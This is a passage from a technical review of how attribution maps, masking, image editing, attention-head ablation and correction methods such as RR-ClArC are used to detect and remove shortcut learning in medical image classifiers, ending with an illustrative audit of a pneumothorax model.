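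However, two normal networks can also give different maps. *Signal or noise?* found a correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of ECG classifiers that differed only in their random seed, although all performed well. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but report no comparison of normal networks with one another, so a similarity of 0.37 could be due to the shortcut or just to the random seed.

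Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to image similarity as the yardstick. In their tests, even maps of pure noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on the three measures. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The formula for SSIM suggests why the results differ so much. For two maps $a$ and $b$, within a small window, it is

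$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}, \qquad C_1 = (0.01L)^2,\quad C_2 = (0.03L)^2$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $L$ the range of values that the software assumes. Take two unrelated noise maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $L = 1$, their SSIM is about 0.005. With $L = 255$, the usual range for stored images, the constants swamp everything else and the SSIM is 0.997. A mismatched range would therefore explain the high scores for noise, and those scores would not count against Adebayo and colleagues' figures.

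A different objection does apply to them, which is that SSIM averages over the whole image, so a small difference that matters hardly affects it. If two maps are identical except for a bright spot on a tag that covers 1% of the film, their similarity is about 0.99. Under this measure, that would count as a failure to flag a problem, even though the bright spot is what an auditor hopes to see.

Cardozo and colleagues propose measuring how well a second classifier can tell from an attribution map whether the network that produced it relies on a shortcut. They added one of three artefacts (a square, a stripe or noise) to two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the second classifier on maps from 140 of these networks and tested it on maps from the other 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is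 the classifier's accuracy in this test, where random guessing would score 0.5.

These are the scores for integrated gradients. The last column covers images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class associated with it.

| Images | Artefact | All images | Unaffected images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 |
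| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Maps of noise scored 0.51, as expected. So maps can contain information about a shortcut even when the image doesn't contain the shortcut or the shortcut has no outline.

An auditor can't easily use that information. The second classifier learned from labelled examples of networks with the same artefact, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed it out in the image. The engineer with the arthritis classifier has one network and no labels, and doesn't know which artefact to plant in other networks to create labelled examples. The maps might also differ because of a side effect of training on altered images, rather than because they show the shortcut.

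A marker that always sits in the same place may be easier to find, because its absence is informative too. In a teaching example, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white square to the top left corner of every training picture of a car. The resulting network scored 98% with the square and 63% without it, and Grad-CAM highlighted the corner even in pictures that had no square. This may not carry over to X-rays, where left-right markers vary more in position and chest drains vary far more.

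### Whether readers notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. The table gives the median ratings for SmoothGrad maps, for TCAV (a method that measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "tag"), and for predictions alone.

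| Participants saw | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the shortcut classifier without a warning. Unwarned participants rated it 3 if they saw the maps and 4 if they saw only predictions, a difference that the researchers mark as statistically significant, so the maps may have had some effect. But a one-point gap is weak evidence, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut classifier a point higher than the normal one.

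The warning did not change the median rating of participants who used maps. Only participants with both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut classifier, and TCAV can test only the concepts that its users think to supply.

A radiologist would know much more about X-rays than these participants did about dogs, but some highlighted regions are ambiguous even to an expert. *Signal or noise?* gives an example from heart traces, where a highlight on the T-wave could mean that the classifier used its height, its shape or the interval that ends with it. Similarly, a highlight on a lung X-ray could mean that the classifier used the tissue or the sharpness of the film there.

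Software can do part of the reader's work by flagging predictions with unusual attributions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for classifiers that receive both an image and text. It measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and their interaction, and compares the result with a reference population. On OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, the classifier normally relied mostly on the text, but a hospital token planted in the image made it rely mostly on the image. Across OpenI and a set of handwritten digits, the method flagged every image shortcut tested and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the shortcut-free inputs tested.

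This can work without anyone recognising the token, but the reference population has to be mostly free of it. If a third of a hospital's films carry the token, relying on it is part of the classifier's usual behaviour, and a developer who doesn't suspect the token has no reason to leave those films out.

### Whether a sound classifier gives the same map

In Adebayo and colleagues' false-alarm test, the normal networks' gradient maps of tagged hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map of the tag, not much lower than the 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag. On dog pictures, the normal networks scored higher, at 0.76 versus 0.71. A bright spot on a tag is therefore poor evidence that the classifier depends on the tag.

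*Feature salience* tests this premise most directly. The researchers trained networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it was on half of each, and in the third it was absent. They measured the watermark's relative importance, which is the average absolute value of the map on the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image.

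The table gives each network's AUC on the three kinds of test images, followed by the relative importance of the watermark in watermarked cat images.

| Watermark in training | AUC, mostly on dogs | AUC, on half of each | AUC, absent | Importance, integrated gradients | Importance, LRP (alpha-beta rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
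| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 | 2.44 | 3.18 |

The maps for every network highlighted the watermark, including those for networks trained on images without one. Even an edge detector gave it an importance of 1.79. Across the five attribution methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes explained at most 3%.

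The researchers conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, and only slightly what the network learned. But the AUCs are also consistent with the maps being more faithful than that. The AUC of the network trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on images where most dogs had a watermark, so the watermark does affect its output. The AUC was higher (0.871) when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs, which suggests that a watermark pushes the network's answer towards "cat". A faithful map of this network should therefore mark the watermark, even though the network wasn't trained to use it.

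The network trained with watermarks on half of each class may also use the watermark pixels, in order to cancel the watermark's effect. Haufe and colleagues point out that attribution methods mark features used this way, called suppressors, too.

The charitable reading doesn't explain everything. When the watermark stopped predicting the class, the performance of the network that had learned the shortcut dropped by far the most, from 0.923 to 0.790. If attribution maps showed how much a network depends on a feature, this network's maps should have marked the watermark most strongly. Instead, the maps of the network trained without watermarks marked it most strongly.

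AUC can't be used to answer the question, because it measures how well a network ranks a whole set of images. A better test would compare the map's values on the watermark with the change in the class score when the watermark is removed from the same picture. The researchers had every test picture with and without the watermark, so they could easily have made this comparison. They also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted as evidence for or against "dog".

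Another of their experiments is less damaging than it appears. They reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant black instead of white, and trained new networks, which performed equally well. Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule of LRP now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for two of the three kinds of network.

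The formulas explain part of this. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the reference, and a reference of zero is black in the first code and white in the second. A pale watermark pixel might have the value 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With an average gradient of size 2, its importance drops from 1.8 to 0.2, although the network treats the picture the same way. This drop comes from the familiar dependence on the reference and doesn't mean that the map ignores the network. The formulas can't be the whole explanation, because the alpha-beta rule of LRP also uses the pixel's value and still gave the watermark more importance after the reversal.

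The network trained with the watermark on half of each class does not use it as a shortcut, since its AUC hardly changes between the three kinds of test images. Yet its integrated gradients maps give the watermark a relative importance of 1.72, compared with 1.89 for the network that does use it as a shortcut. An auditor could not tell the two networks apart by looking at a map, even if both maps were faithful.

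*Feature salience* is partly a criticism of Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the source tag in horse pictures, and they do not appear to have published a reply. They had evidence beyond the maps for their other discovery, the padding around aeroplane pictures, because they altered the padding and saw the output change. Without such a test, a highlighted tag or border is only a reason to investigate.

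## Confirming a suspected shortcut and correcting the model

To find out whether a classifier depends on a highlighted tag or border, a developer has to change the image or the network and measure how the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative films. Other researchers have covered regions of the image, added signs of disease to a healthy film, or switched off parts of the network. If the test confirms a shortcut, the developer can try to remove it, and then has to test the corrected model as well.

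### Covering the anatomy that matters

A classifier that detects lung disease from the lungs should fail when it can't see them. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to recognise five findings, using full X-rays, X-rays with the lungs covered, or X-rays with everything except the lungs covered. The cover followed either the outline of the lungs or a rectangular box around them.

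The networks trained on films with the lungs hidden still detected disease better than chance. When the researchers tested each network on films masked the same way as its training films, the AUC for pleural effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. The lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74, on films with a box over the lungs.

The right baseline for these figures is a simple model that received only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, rather than chance. That model reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. A network can probably estimate all three inputs from what remains of the film. But the networks did clearly better than the simple model, so they must have used other information too.

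Training on masked films shows that information about the diagnosis exists outside the lungs, but not that a network trained on full films uses it. This limitation is also the main objection to ROAR. Sourget and colleagues therefore tested the full-film networks on masked films as well. For all five findings, these networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs, cut out along their outline. For effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis, they performed near or below chance when shown only the lungs.

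A film that shows only the lungs is mostly black, so the network may fail on it because the image is unusual rather than because it relies on a shortcut. The networks' internal features support this explanation. On average, the features for films with only the lungs had a similarity of 0.76 to those for the full film, compared with 0.90 for films without the lungs.

Covering the lungs also leaves some real signs of disease in view. The heart stays visible when the cover follows the lung outline, and the fluid in an effusion may lie just outside that outline. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read masked films. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease on films with the lungs covered, and one was an enlarged heart. The resident therefore couldn't see most of what the networks used. This is a strong reason to suspect a shortcut, but a faint real sign could produce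 the same result, and the test doesn't identify what the networks used.

### The right region for the wrong reason

The same researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, using 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow inside the disc, because a cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma. A large disc is not itself a sign of the disease.

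Masking revealed no obvious problem. The AUC was 0.68 on full photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone and 0.58 without the disc. SHAP maps of the full photographs highlighted the disc and the edges of the eye, which look different in photographs from each of the three cameras.

Sourget and colleagues then made the visible cut-out slightly larger on the glaucoma photographs but not on the healthy ones. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0, so these networks evidently treated a larger cut-out as a sign of glaucoma. A map that highlights the disc looks the same whether a network uses the cup's size relative to the disc or only the disc's size. But the cut-out's sharp outline makes its size unusually easy to detect, so the network trained on full photographs may not rely on the same shortcut.

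### Adding a disease to a healthy film

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray. The software combines two existing generative models without further training: RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text descriptions, and a version of Stable Diffusion that starts from an existing image. It adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it step by step, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Adding more noise allows larger changes to the X-ray but risks changing the patient's anatomy too.

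Two radiology readers checked 800 edited films and found 745 of them realistic. Each of six findings was present in 89% to 99% of the cases where it was requested. The researchers dropped two others, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared less reliably.

They then took films without any finding, added one disease at a time and recorded all the outputs of four existing classifiers. Adding fluid to the lungs (edema) should not make a classifier more confident that the patient has a hernia, but outputs for unrelated diseases changed in all four. Even in Ark+, the least affected classifier, adding a lung mass raised the outputs for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles, relative to its predictions for the whole collection. ElixrB's outputs changed most, with shifts of 58 to 75 percentiles for pneumonia and edema.

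These figures probably overstate the problem. For most other diseases, the readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the films whose prompts specified that disease, and for edema they saw one in 92%. A classifier is correct to report an enlarged heart on a film that shows one. Percentiles can also exaggerate the problem, because healthy films tend to receive probabilities close to zero, where a tiny increase can move a film far up the ranking.

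The comparison also lacks a control. Cooke and colleagues compared each original film with six edited versions, each with a disease added. If they had also passed films through the editor without adding a disease, they could have measured how much the classifiers respond to the editing itself. With that control, editing is a stronger test than covering a region, because it compares the same patient with and without one feature.

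### Switching off attention heads

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a shortcut by examining all 144 attention heads of a ViT-B/16. One head concentrated far more than the others on a single patch. On one film, 34.6% of its attention went to a patch with text in the corner. On 123 of 200 COVID-19 films, it attended more than twice as strongly to the top left corner as to the centre. When they painted over the text with the surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half on those 123 films and hardly changed on the rest.

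The head does respond to corner text. To see whether diagnoses depend on it, the researchers switched off the same head in a chest X-ray classifier, first alone and then together with two other suspicious heads.

| Heads switched off | Predictions changed, films where the head watched the corner | Predictions changed, other films |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% |

If the classifier relied on the text through these heads, the first group should have changed more often. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many other places, so tests of its output miss a real shortcut. But a network that ignores the text when making a diagnosis would produce the same table.

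That second explanation is plausible because they found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, so the head cannot have learned to read corner text in order to predict a disease. They also switched it off in classifiers that other people had fine-tuned. A separate experiment showed only that the head still attended to the corner after they fine-tuned the network on X-rays.

A simple comparison of the classifier's diagnoses with and without the text on the films could separate the two explanations. Removing the text blocks every route it could take through the network, so if the classifier uses the text, its diagnoses should change, however many heads carry the information. Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed the text but measured only where the head attended afterwards. They say that mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing can't, but they did not compare the diagnoses,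 which is the most important behavioural test.

A developer learns little from switching off a component if the model's predictions stay the same. But if predictions change only on films with the suspected feature, the component probably carries information about that feature.

### From a cluster of maps to a corrected model

*Reveal2Revise* is a procedure that guides developers from suspecting a shortcut to correcting the network. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues extended it in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) and tested it on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart traces (ECGs). The data already contained artefacts such as rulers and pacemakers, and they added an artificial one to each dataset: a black circle on 20% of melanoma pictures, a timestamp on 10% of endoscopy images with disease, extra brightness in 10% of chest X-rays with an enlarged heart, and noise in half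 of the ECGs from one diagnostic class.

The first step is to look for unusual groups of explanations. SpRAy groups ordinary attribution maps, so it found the black circles, which always surround the lesion. Rulers can lie anywhere, so their maps were scattered. Grouping the relevance values from a deeper layer, averaged or pooled over position, put the ruler images in the same group. A very common shortcut may not look unusual. The noisy ECGs formed a clear group, but they made up half of their class, so they did not stand out.

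Next, a person labels the images in a suspicious group $t=1$ and the others $t=0$. The software takes each image's activations $a(x)$, the list of numbers that one layer produces, and computes a direction:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For yes-or-no labels, this is the average activation on images with the artefact minus the average on those without it. Suppose a layer has two channels, whose average activations are (1, 1) on films without a pacemaker and (4, 5) on films with one. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $h = (0.6, 0.8)$.

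The third step scores every other image by projecting its activations onto this direction:

$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

A film with activations (4, 6) scores 7.2, while the average film without a pacemaker scores 1.4, so someone should check it. The reviewer corrects the labels of the highest-scoring films, the software recomputes the direction, and these steps repeat until the labels stop changing. For this ranking, Pahde and colleagues used the weights of a linear classifier as the direction, which predict the presence of an artefact better. The choice of layer matters a lot. On VGG16, the AUC for finding pacemakers was 0.98 with the tenth convolutional layer and 0.70 with the fourth.

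The fourth step maps the artefact by running LRP back to the pixels from the products $a_k h_k$ instead of the usual class score. On the best layer of a ResNet-50, 74% of the resulting relevance fell on the timestamp. For the black circle, the overlap with the true region never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded only to the circle's border.

The developer then corrects the network and tests it on two sets of images, one without the artefact and one with the artefact added to images of every class. The second set is more important because the artefact no longer predicts the class there.

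### Ways to correct a network

One approach adds a penalty to the training loss. "Right for the right reasons" (RRR) penalises the gradient on pixels that a mask $m$ marks as irrelevant:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \Big(m_i\,\frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

RR-ClArC applies the same idea to an inner layer. It penalises $(\nabla_a f \cdot h)^2$, the squared rate at which the class score changes along the artefact's direction $h$. The penalty needs no mask, so it also works for artefacts such as brightness.

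P-ClArC requires no retraining. Whenever the network runs, the software moves the activations along $h$ until their score matches $s_0$, the average score of images without the artefact:

$$a' = a - (h^\top a - s_0)\,h$$

The film with activations (4, 6) now has activations (0.52, 1.36) and a score of 1.4. If the second channel also responds to the size of the heart, the network loses some of that information too. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". A reactive version of the method limits the damage by changing only images that seem to contain the artefact.

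Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects a model by adding to its training data. Software alters an image just enough to flip the model's prediction, and an expert or another model checks whether the true class has changed. If the software flips the prediction for a pneumonia patient's X-ray by erasing only a hospital tag, the true class is still pneumonia, so CFKD adds the altered X-ray to the training set with that label.

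Group reweighting splits the images by both class and shortcut, for example into pneumothorax with and without a drain, and healthy lungs with and without a drain. Group DRO trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is currently highest. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the network's last layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

Pahde and colleagues compared the penalties and projections. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-50, first on images without the artefact and then with it:

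| Correction | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| RRR | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 / **0.76** | 0.97 / **0.96** | 0.82 / **0.79** |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

RR-ClArC almost closed the gap on endoscopy images and chest X-rays. Plain P-ClArC lowered performance by 14 percentage points on endoscopy images without a timestamp, and the reactive version avoided that loss. The researchers added these artefacts themselves, so they had perfect artefact labels, which a hospital would not have.

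Edited films can also serve as training data. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on real films together with films edited with RoentMod. For five of six findings on PadChest, it beat an existing classifier trained only on real films from the same source. The two classifiers had different training splits, so removing shortcuts may not explain the whole gain. The new classifier also learned a new error. Each edited film was meant to show exactly one disease, and the classifier tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

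### Correction with little data

Delzer and Bender (2026) made the comparison closest to a hospital's situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They tested CFKD, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR on synthetic and real images, with little data and a very strong shortcut. The shortcut was just as strong in the validation set, which developers use to choose settings. By contrast, studies that introduce a correction method often validate it on data with many images where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

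The methods that use explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved the networks most consistently. The comparison may have favoured these methods, because Bender also helped to develop CFKD and the study applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran the methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy's clusters. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when one group was very small. The second problem is hard to avoid because a handful of counterexamples may not form their own cluster. Those images are also the most important for the correction.

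Small groups also make validation unreliable. Suppose a validation set of 500 films includes only 10 counterexamples, and one correction gets 70% of counterexamples right in the long run while another gets 50%. On those 10 films, the worse correction will do at least as well as the better one about 24% of the time.

Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. If a correction raises accuracy on the counterexamples by 50 percentage points but lowers it by 2 points on the other 490 films, overall accuracy falls by about 1 point. A developer who picks the model with the highest validation accuracy would then keep the uncorrected one. Collecting more counterexamples, even a few dozen, may help more than trying another correction method.

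### Why a cleaner map proves little

After a correction, it is natural to look at the maps again and check that the tag no longer lights up. Pahde and colleagues' results show how misleading this can be. Each row compares a network before and after correction:

| Network and correction | Measured use of the artefact | Performance when the artefact is present |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, skin, RR-ClArC | Sensitivity along $h$: 1.47 → 0.00 | Accuracy: 0.27 → 0.31 |
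| Transformer, endoscopy, RRR | Relevance on the artefact: 0.21 → 0.12 | Accuracy: 0.42 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, skin, RRR | Relevance on the artefact: 0.55 → 0.53 | Accuracy: 0.28 → 0.51 |
| ECG network, RRR | Relevance on the artefact: 0.48 → 0.57 | False positive rate: 0.43 → 0.32 |

Judging by the explanation in the first row, the correction worked completely, but the network still gets more than two thirds of the images wrong. In the last row, the map looks worse after the correction, although the network makes fewer false alarms.

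A penalty on gradients can produce a clean map without removing the network's dependence on a shortcut. The gradient is zero where the class score has levelled off, as in the earlier one-pixel examples, so the penalty may be zero even if removing a corner marker would lower the score a lot. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the score at the training images while the network still depends on the marker.

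The direction $h$ may also capture only part of the artefact, so the network can still use the rest. Alternatively, the network may stop using the marker and adopt a different shortcut. The attribution map would then correctly show no reliance on the marker, but the diagnosis would be no better. Pahde and colleagues do not establish what happened in the transformer.

### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital has trained a pneumothorax classifier on its own films, and several attribution maps highlight the chest drain. The numbers below are invented. The team sets its thresholds before it starts and reserves some films for the final test.

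| Step | Result | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrupt the maps in stages and check that their faithfulness score gets worse | It gets steadily worse | If it doesn't, ignore the maps and treat the drain as a guess |
| 2. Count drains in the training films | 70% of pneumothorax films, 2% of others | If the shares are equal, the drain did not predict the label here, so stop |
| 3. Paint out the drain, and separately an equal area elsewhere | Median probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, and to 0.88 for the control | If both fall equally, the editing is at fault, so replace the editor |
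| 4. Add a drain to healthy films, and separately a harmless wire | 38% become positive, against 2% with the wire | If neither step 3 nor step 4 shows an effect specific to the drain, stop and treat the map as a false alarm |
| 5. Compare real pneumothorax films | The classifier detects 94% with a drain and 62% without | If there is no gap, monitor the classifier but don't retrain it yet |
| 6. Correct the classifier and repeat steps 3 to 5 on the films set aside | It detects 78% without a drain, and 9% of healthy films with an added drain become positive | If only the maps improve, reject the correction |

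Step 4 is necessary because step 3 misses the shortcut if the lung edge alone is enough for the classifier to make the same prediction. Step 4 avoids this problem by using a healthy film, which has no such edge.

Step 5 measures the harm to patients, but it can't confirm the shortcut without the editing tests. Small pneumothoraces are harder to see and less likely to be drained, so even a classifier that doesn't use the shortcut might miss a larger share of untreated cases than treated ones. Where possible, the team should compare treated and untreated pneumothoraces of similar size.

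A detection rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 untreated cases and about 21 points with 20. A team with only 20 cases should collect more before deciding whether the correction worked.

In step 6, the team should also check that the corrected classifier still detects pneumothorax in treated patients and hasn't started to miss it in other groups. If the classifier passes but its maps still highlight the drain, the team should trust the repeated editing tests over the maps. The team then makes maps for a new sample of films, including some from another hospital. If those maps concentrate on something else, such as an oxygen tube, the team returns to step 2 with the tube as the suspected shortcut.
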